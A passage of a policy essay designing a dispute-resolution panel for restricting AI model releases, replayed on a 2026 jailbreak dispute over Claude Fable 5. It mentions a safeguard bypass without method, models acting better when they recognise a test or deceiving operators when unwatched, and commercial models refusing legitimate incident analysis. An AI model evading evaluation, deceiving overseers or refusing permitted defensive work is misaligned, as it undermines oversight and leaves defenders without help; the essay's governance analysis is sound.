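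The model so far assumes an instant ruling. Suppose instead that the dispute starts on release day and that losses build up evenly over the 49 days until the next release. At H = 1,900, either default position leads to a loss of 95 over the whole period. A 28-day wait for the ruling therefore leads to a loss of 54, and errors in the ruling add 16 over the remaining 21 days. The total is about 70, compared with 38 for an instant ruling.

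A 14-day ruling with the same error rates would produce a total loss of 54, the same as a 28-day ruling that was never wrong. With these numbers, no improvement in accuracy could justify the extra two weeks. This result depends on when the dispute begins. If an evaluator raises it four weeks before the planned release, waiting for the ruling adds almost no loss.

The default position matters more when H is far from 1,900. Leaving the model available during the dispute leads to smaller losses when H is below that figure, and withholding it does when H is above. British safety law keeps a ban in force during an appeal, which makes sense when an inspector has already found a serious danger and the repair is cheap.

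Staged access can reduce the loss from waiting. Suppose limiting a model to approved customers cuts H by 90% and D by half. At H = 1,900, the expected loss over the whole period falls from 95 to 57. If staged access is the default during a 28-day dispute, the total loss is 49, compared with about 70 under either other default.

This works only if officials can choose customers who get much of the benefit and pose little of the risk. Cyber defence meets this condition fairly well, and the Commerce Department used an approved list for Mythos 5 in June. Choosing customers would be harder for a model whose main benefit was helping millions of people with ordinary office work.

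A formal argument also supports expanding access gradually. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator that caps how widely a firm can deploy a technology and changes the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that such a cap gives society the best worst-case result, even if the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how much it discounts harm to others. They assume that nobody can reverse an expansion. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, so a regulator could probably raise the cap somewhat faster than their result implies. Access to open weights can't be expanded gradually, because publishing them makes them available to everyone at once.

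### The value of waiting for information

Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a similar problem in land use in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A developer can build on a wilderness next year if it turns out to have little value, but can't restore it after building if it turns out to be precious. Waiting therefore has value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the decision is uncertain and irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

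Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, with p = 0.05, D = 100 and H = 1,000, and that a test would take 14 days. The expected loss is 50 from publishing now and 95 from never publishing. Waiting 14 days for the test brings a loss of 27. If the test is always right, there is no further loss, so waiting is better than publishing now by 23.

The saving depends heavily on how accurate the test is. Waiting costs 39 in total if the error rates are 0.1, which is still worthwhile, but 51 if they are 0.2, slightly more than publishing at once. A regulator that asks for time should therefore have to say what it expects to learn and how reliable the answer will be.

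If the developer instead keeps the same model on its own servers, and any harm builds up evenly, leaving the model available for the 14 days has an expected loss of 14, because the developer can withdraw it if it fails the test. Withholding it has an expected loss of 27. So with identical estimates of risk and benefit, a provisional ruling should hold back the open weights and leave the hosted model available. This comparison understates the expected loss from releasing open weights, because people can keep misusing the copies long after the 49 days.

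The argument for waiting is weaker when some of the information comes only from deployment. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Testers can attack an unreleased model's filters, but some flaws appear only when many people use the model. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards after Anthropic had released it.

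The June suspension also shows that learning does not always require a hold. Anthropic could have trained its new filter and run its comparison with other models while Fable was still on sale. The hold may have protected people while Anthropic worked on the filter, but it probably produced little information that Anthropic could not have gathered without it.

### If nobody agrees on the numbers

Swygert also objected that Posner never put numbers into his formula, and that nobody could. Posner accepted that judges usually can't quantify these factors and said the formula was only meant to help them think. In an AI dispute, p and H would be even harder to estimate than the value of the surgical staplers in Posner's case, and each side would offer numbers that favored it.

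The decision-maker often needs only a rough estimate of H. In the example, the fast ruling is the best choice over a 16-fold range of H. But honest estimates could easily differ by more than a factor of 16. In the Fable dispute, the officials' account implied a very large H, while Anthropic's implied one close to zero.

Tests can narrow some of these gaps, for example by checking whether other public models can do the same things. The rest of the disagreement is about how much harm is worth risking for how much benefit, and a legislature could settle that in advance. By Posner's reasoning, the decision-maker should hold a model if the chance that it is unsafe exceeds D ÷ (D + H). If legislators decided that H was typically 19 times D, the threshold would be 5%. The decision-maker would then have to estimate only the chance that the model is unsafe, and the parties could challenge that estimate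 with evidence.

### If the possible harm is extreme

Suppose an unsafe model would cause harm of 1,000,000. Always holding still gives a loss of 95, but the fast ruling now gives a loss of about 10,000. The decision-maker would have to wrongly clear fewer than about 0.15% of unsafe models to do better than always holding. Showing that a panel was this reliable would require testing it on about 2,000 unsafe models and finding no mistakes. The same reasoning would justify holding nearly every model indefinitely, since no developer can prove that the chance of danger is below 1 in 10,000.

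H should be the average harm from an unsafe model, not the worst imaginable harm. If 1 in 1,000 unsafe models would cause a catastrophe with a harm of 1,000,000, this adds 1,000 to H. But if the true figure is 1 in 100, it adds 10,000, and always holding is the better rule. The choice of rule then depends on a tiny probability that nobody can measure well.

In cybersecurity, a hold might also allow a catastrophe if it keeps defenders from finding a flaw before an attacker does, since the same skill helps both sides. This argument against a hold is less convincing for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch. If a dispute is about whether a model would help someone start a pandemic, a 28-day ruling should not clear the model, and the developer should withhold it until a fuller evaluation is finished.

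### If delay makes people less safe

The security professionals who signed June's open letter about Fable argued the opposite, saying the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). The expected-loss model can include this by adding defenders' losses to D. If those losses were 60, the useful range for H would rise to between 760 and 12,160. Defenders also lose something when a regulator withholds an unsafe model, so the benefit they would have gained from that model should be subtracted from H.

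An incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows that the loss can be real. After an autonomous agent broke into its systems in July 2026, its staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model they ran themselves. Filters caused the refusals, but a hold on the commercial models would have made them unavailable altogether.

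Commey argues that the effect of withholding a model depends on who can find a substitute first. A government or a well-funded criminal group may steal the model, copy its behaviour or use a foreign one, while a small hospital waits. In Commey's main example, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get an equivalent, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, a skilled attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking one, and a defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it would therefore add more to defenders' capability than to skilled attackers'. Release would also help unskilled attackers, who have few other options.

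These rates are assumptions, and the results are sensitive to them. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 18% of them, but this share ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how widely the assumptions could vary. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44%, and giving defenders a head start before publication was best in 31%. These are shares of the combinations Commey chose to test, not the chances that each policy is right.

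A head start protects people only if defenders finish their work before attackers catch up. With the rates in Commey's main example, a chosen defender has about a 70% chance of doing so within a year, but only a 17% chance within 28 days. Staged access during a short dispute would let defenders start fixing flaws, but most would still be working on them when the ruling came.

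## A provisional ruling procedure for AI models, tested on the Fable dispute

A provisional ruling procedure for AI models would need rules on who may start a dispute, who decides it, how quickly, and what happens to the model in the meantime. The procedure described here is a constructed example that nobody has proposed in this form. Most of its rules are based on what worked or failed in construction, safety regulation or the recent AI disputes. If it had existed in June 2026, a panel could probably have decided within five days whether to keep Claude Fable 5 off the market. The panel's full ruling would have come ten days after the government lifted its order.

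The closest real proposal is Rasser's (2026) *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. He wants Congress to create an agency that would respond to an acute threat with a 72-hour review and a temporary order, then give a written determination within 30 days. He thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would only check one specific claim against test results it already held. The constructed procedure also has a short deadline and a longer one. But Rasser's agency would review the model, order the restriction and write the determination itself, whereas in the constructed procedure the regulator argues its case and a separate panel decides.

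### Referral, question and default position

The developer, the regulator or a listed evaluator that had tested the model could refer a dispute. Evaluators need this right because they usually have no legal claim to take to court. A rival or customer could not refer a dispute, but could give its evidence to a listed evaluator, which would have to reproduce the result before referring the dispute. A regulator that ordered a model withdrawn would have to refer its own order the same day.

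In each referral, the panel would decide only whether the version, with its safeguards on, gives an attacker of a stated skill and budget materially more help with a stated dangerous task than other available models would. The referring party would specify the version, the attacker and the task. As in construction, the panel would have no authority to answer any other question.

A fixed question would have helped in June. The argument began with a jailbreak, but Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means a product reaching people who should not have it. A jailbreak does not prove that this has happened, and it could happen even if the model's filter were perfect.

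The default would depend on how easily someone could undo a mistake. A hosted model already on sale would stay on sale. The regulator could override this with an emergency order, which would lapse after five days unless the panel confirmed it. An unreleased model would stay with whichever customers already had it, and a developer would have to wait before publishing weights.

### The panel and its access to evidence

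Each panel would have one lawyer and two technical experts. A public registrar would draw them at random from a standing list, so neither side could choose a friendly panel or nominating body. The European Commission can already keep a standing list of independent experts and appoint from it without a new selection process. Nobody who had done paid work for a leading developer in the past 12 months could sit on a panel. Either side could object to a member, but the registrar would send the objection to the other side, which RICS failed to do in *Eurocom*. The panel's funding would have to continue through a government shutdown, unlike the funding for the NTSB's judges.

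The developer would keep a frozen copy of the disputed version, including its filters, because *Chevron* shows how useful later tests can be. The panel's testers could have as much access as the developer's own staff. They could also set a minimum speed and capacity for that access, as the Commission can, so that a developer could not delay the tests with a slow connection.

To protect trade secrets, the panel could copy the Commission's rules on access to its files. Under those rules, outside lawyers and experts sometimes have to read the documents on the Commission's premises, and they must report any job they take with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

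Classified evidence is harder to handle. The chair and at least one expert would need security clearances, and the developer would appoint a cleared lawyer to see and answer the evidence. Evidence that this lawyer could not see might support a hold for the first five days but not afterwards, so officials would sometimes have to choose between protecting a source and keeping a model off the market. The rule is this strict because, in the Pentagon case, officials dropped a mistaken claim within a week once Anthropic could answer it.

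### Deadlines, burden of proof and orders

The referring party would file all its evidence at the start. The panel would decide within five days whether to restrict the model temporarily, and give a reasoned ruling within 28 days. It could take up to 14 more days only if the side disadvantaged by the interim decision agreed, since the other side would be happy to wait.

Like the judges who review the FAA's emergency orders in five days, the panel would have no time for witnesses. But it would not have to assume, as they do, that the regulator's allegations are true, because it could have someone try the disputed jailbreak, which often takes only hours.

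Throughout the procedure, whoever wanted the restriction would have to show that the chance of the model being unsafe was above a threshold legislators had set in advance. The threshold would be lower for graver harms and for models with open weights. Because the developer holds most of the evidence, the panel could draw conclusions from any refusal to hand it over.

Rasser proposes a ladder of responses so that officials need not choose between doing nothing and pulling a model. The panel would have a similar choice:

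| What the panel finds | Order |
|---|---|
| The failure gives attackers little or nothing new | Clear |
| The failure is narrow and the developer can fix it | Clear with conditions, such as a new filter by a set date |
| The help is serious, but approved customers could use the model safely | Staged access |
| The help is serious and limiting access would not contain it | Hold |

A hold would expire after 60 days unless the panel renewed it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* suggests 30 days for emergency orders, renewable only with new evidence. Sixty days is safer because courts took 17 and 30 days to give interim rulings in Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon, and a hold should not expire because a judge was too busy to rule. Renewal also should not require new evidence. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is no safer a month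 later, so showing that the old evidence is still valid should be enough.

Either side could ask a court to decide the dispute afresh, using later tests of the frozen copy, and the panel's ruling would stay in force in the meantime. If the panel cleared a model, the regulator could not use the same evidence to restrict it under another law. A second panel would independently decide a sample of cases to estimate the error rate.

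### The first five days of the replay

Suppose that on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department refers the dispute instead of sending its letter.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Friday 12 June | Commerce files Amazon's report, the registrar appoints a panel, and Anthropic freezes a copy of Fable |
| 1 | Saturday 13 June | Testers repeat Amazon's technique |
| 2 | Sunday 14 June | Testers give the same tasks to other public models |
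| 3 | Monday 15 June | Testers try the technique on a few harder flaws, and Anthropic files its answer |
| 4 | Tuesday 16 June | Both sides comment on the results, and the panel hears any classified evidence |
| 5 | Wednesday 17 June | The panel decides whether to restrict Fable for now |

This timetable is a reasonable estimate. Anthropic said on the first night that other public models could find the same flaws, so it had presumably made some comparisons within hours. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* reports that on 14 June security specialists published their open letter asking Commerce for a transparent technical review. On that date in the replay, the review is in its second day.

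By 17 June the panel would probably know that the technique worked and that much weaker models could write the same exploit, which were the main facts Anthropic published on 30 June. The panel would most likely clear Fable on condition that Anthropic builds a better filter and watches for the technique in the meantime. A cautious panel might choose staged access for another week or two, because it could not learn much from one day of testing on harder flaws. If the technique had brought out the abilities of Mythos on even a few of those flaws, a hold would have been right.

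Fable was unavailable for 18 days. With a conditional clearance, it would have stayed on sale throughout, or been unavailable for five days if Commerce had also used an emergency order.

Britain's AI Security Institute would have been an obvious choice of tester, but the June order applied to its British staff. Any emergency order would therefore need to exempt the panel's testers.

### The full ruling on 10 July

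The 28-day deadline falls on Friday 10 July, which leaves time for several tests that nobody could finish in the first five days.

| Question | By 17 June | By 10 July |
|---|---|---|
| Did the technique get past a safeguard? | Yes | Yes |
| Could other public models do the same? | Yes, for the tasks in the report | Tested on a wider range of tasks |
| Did it bring out Mythos-level abilities? | First indication only | Mostly answered |
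| Does the new filter stop it? | No filter yet | Answered for this technique |
| How many harmless requests does the filter block? | Unknown | Measured on a sample |
| What would a broader jailbreak cost an attacker? | Unknown | Rough estimate |
| Does a universal jailbreak exist? | Unknown | Still unknown unless someone finds one |

The most important question is whether the technique brought out Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only get the model to do things its filters block as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor. To check this, testers would collect unpublished flaws that weaker models miss, then compare Fable under the technique with Mythos 5 at finding them. Collecting suitable flaws would probably take longer than running the tests.

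Anthropic needed about two weeks to build its new filter, which leaves about two more to test it. The testers would have to check which model had answered each request, because when Fable's filters block a request, Anthropic now passes it to Claude Opus 4.8. They could also measure how many harmless requests the filter blocks, and that measurement might have been the most useful part of the ruling for programmers.

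The models available for comparison would have changed during the case. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, so a jailbreak that gave attackers an advantage on 12 June might have given them none by 10 July. The panel should use the models available in June to decide whether a restriction had been justified, and those available in July to decide whether to continue it.

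Some disagreements would still have remained after the ruling, including the legal one about exports and the policy one about how many defenders' requests are worth blocking. A clearance also would not have removed officials' other reasons for distrusting Anthropic. Commerce might well have started a second case, about which organisations had access to Mythos 5, after losing the argument over Fable's filters.

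The actual dispute ended on 30 June, so negotiation was quicker than the 28-day clock. But Anthropic had to negotiate with its best model switched off, and a finding on day five that Haiku could write the same exploit would have strengthened its position considerably. The replay makes the procedure look better than it would in a new dispute, because we now know which tests mattered.

### Gaming the procedure

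| Tactic | Counter-measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A developer launches early so that customers depend on the model before anyone can object | 14 days' notice of major releases | Developers wait even when nobody objects |
| A party saves evidence for launch day or the last hour | A duty to report serious flaws within 48 hours, with extra time for the other side if evidence is late | Slower rulings |
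| A developer picks a lenient evaluator | Random assignment, and a register of every test a developer commissions | The evaluator may lack the right skills |
| A rival makes a weak complaint | A listed evaluator must reproduce the result, and the rival must declare its interest | A genuine warning takes a day or two longer |
| A model behaves better because it recognises a test | Realistic tasks sent through ordinary customer accounts | More time, and still no certainty |
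| A developer or regulator uses a small change to the model to escape a ruling | The ruling covers later versions unless the change clearly affects the risk | Real improvements wait up to five days for a check |

Fourteen days is 29% of the 49-day gap between releases, but the notice period could overlap with the testing that developers already do before release. Rasser expects his own 30-day review to run largely in parallel with that testing. If a developer launched before the notice period ended, the panel would ignore any harm that a hold caused to customers who signed up early.

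When a party submits evidence late, giving its opponent extra time and ordering the late party to pay the opponent's costs is a weaker deterrent than excluding the evidence, but it is safer. If the excluded evidence showed a real danger, the public would suffer for one party's misconduct.

Rasser wants several accredited evaluators to compete, as a defence against capture by industry. Queensland's experience with competing nominating companies suggests that competition could make capture more likely if developers choose their own evaluators. This is less of a problem if the registrar assigns the work. Anthropic also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, so that none depends on a single developer.

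Amazon illustrates why evidence from rivals should be checked but not banned. It competes with Anthropic, invests in it and sells it computing power. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative, and one source suggested that the government had asked for its feedback. Competitors have the skill to find serious flaws, and a company that reports one at a government's request is hardly manipulating the process.

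Whether the model could tell it was being tested would have mattered little in the Fable dispute, because an attack that gets past the filters shows they have failed either way. It matters more when a test finds nothing wrong, particularly if the dispute is about whether a model would deceive its operators when it thought nobody was watching. Good behaviour under test is weak evidence that it would not. A panel that could not settle the question in 28 days should say so and not treat the result as proof of safety. Developers might also recognise the testers and tighten the filters only for the testers' accounts, so the panel would need the Commission's power to have logging switched off.

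The Commission can reopen a closed case if it relied on misleading information or if the risk has changed significantly. The same test could decide whether a small change to a model justifies a new ruling. It would stop a developer from escaping a hold by renaming the model, or a regulator from seeking a hold again just because the version number had changed.

### Are there enough neutral experts?

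The panels would not need many people. At the rate of early 2026, the leading laboratories make about 46 flagship releases a year. If somebody disputed one in five, there would be about nine cases a year. Nine technical experts could fill the 18 seats reserved for them by each sitting twice a year. A list of 30 would allow for conflicts of interest and overlapping cases.

The shortage of testers is more serious. According to Rasser, CAISI, the government's AI-testing body, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which was a party to the June dispute. Rasser would borrow staff from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories, but NSA staff would not look neutral either, because the agency reportedly pressed for controls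 on Anthropic.

Paying well for short appointments and hiring academics would help. Few people know enough about biological weapons, and many of them work for governments, so a panel on that subject might have to accept experts with declared interests on both sides.

### Ruling without an agreed standard

Anthropic wrote in June that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. One stopgap is to hold each developer to its published promises, much as an adjudicator holds parties to a contract. Another is to ask whether a model gives attackers anything they could not get from competing models.

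The two standards give opposite answers in the Fable dispute. The safeguard failed by the standard of Anthropic's own promises, but the failure was harmless compared with other models. The objection is strong because a panel with no set standard would decide the case simply by choosing which of the two to apply.

The constructed procedure uses the comparison, because the other standard would penalize the developers that promised the most. But legislators would still have to set the threshold for acceptable risk. The Atlantic Council wants officials to publish which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a developer gets and how it can appeal. With those rules in place, a panel could rule on most disputes even if the scientific methods were still changing.

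An agency may be too slow to write the standard. Under the usual American process for a major rule, the White House can take 90 days to review the draft, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90 (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). That is up to 240 days, or nearly five release intervals, not counting the time to write the rule. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI rules from most of this process. Congress could also put the thresholds in the statute and let the agency update only the test methods.

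### Secret evidence and secret rules

The US government has recently made its AI reviews more secret. In June, officials told CAISI, which had released more than 40 evaluations, to stop publishing them, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the White House's voluntary review framework. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include the seven-page framework itself.

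A panel can't fairly apply a rule that the developer has never read, though it can fairly keep evidence secret. The Atlantic Council sensibly argues that some technical details of the tests may have to stay classified, but that the criteria for restricting a company should be public. In June, the panel could have published its finding about Fable's filters without revealing the jailbreak.

Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the government is reviewing the right models. Techdirt, quoting Axios, reports that the framework will exclude open models. If so, it leaves out the releases where a mistake is hardest to undo.

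Some officials would never show their best evidence to outsiders, even thoroughly vetted ones. Under the constructed procedure, those officials would lose the hold after five days. Governments may find this rule unacceptable, and it is probably the one they would fight hardest to remove.

### Governments that refuse to be bound

A panel cannot enforce its own rulings. A president who disliked a clearance could look for another statute to block the model, and the contractor in *Persero* spent six and a half years trying to collect on a binding decision against a state-owned company.

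Congress could make this harder by requiring a ruling before any agency restricts a deployed model for more than five days, whichever law the agency relies on. The Atlantic Council similarly suggests that BIS could enforce a restriction only after CAISI issues a written finding. Courts could then simply check whether there was a ruling. They are fairly good at enforcing such requirements, and the government responded to Judge Lin's injunction by appealing it.

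Foreign developers are a bigger gap, because an American panel could stop American companies from hosting a Chinese model but could not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights. Rasser suggests that allied governments recognise one another's security evaluations, starting with an existing network of 10 members. That would save developers from repeating the same tests in several countries, but it would not cover governments outside the group.

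### Limits under US law

The procedure would need an act of Congress. American courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has such authority over the release of AI models. Legion Legaltech used the same doctrine in its lawsuit over the Fable order.

The First Amendment might also apply, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether it protects AI models or their output. Mark and Scher think it probably protects training algorithms and the text people produce with a model, but not the weights, because weights instruct a machine and don't communicate ideas between people. If they are right, a hold on open weights would be easier to defend in court than a hold on a hosted model. That would suit the constructed procedure, which leans towards waiting only when a model's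 weights are open.

If a court did treat a hold as a restriction on speech before publication, known as a prior restraint, the scheme would need four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- prompt decisions
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The constructed procedure has deadlines and court review, but its standards would depend on what Congress wrote. The burden of proof needs more care, because the government would be enforcing the hold even if a private evaluator referred the dispute, and might therefore have to take over the evaluator's case. An order aimed at particular subjects, such as instructions for making a weapon, could face a stricter test that requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Mark and Scher think meeting that test is difficult but possible.

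Due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes something away, affects the first five days most. Courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the extent to which more safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Georgia suspended an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without considering whether he was at fault. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court said the state must first hold a hearing on whether he might reasonably be liable. But in 1908 the Court had allowed Chicago to seize spoiled food without a prior hearing.

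An emergency order against an AI model could fall on either side of that line. It would be easier to defend if officials issued it the day they learned of an imminent danger than if they had known about the danger for three weeks. A panel decision within five days would help in both cases.

Congress would also have to be careful about who appoints the panel. People who make binding decisions for the federal government generally count as its officers, and the Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint them. A registrar probably could not appoint the panel alone, but a court could appoint everyone on the standing list, and the registrar could then draw names for each case.

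Until Congress acts, a weaker version of the procedure could be set up by contract. CAISI already has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and each could include a clause sending disagreements about test results to a neutral panel. The developer would have to obey the panel because it had promised to, as builders did under some standard subcontracts before 1998. The Commerce Department would keep its export-control powers, so the clause would protect a developer only while the department chose not to use them.
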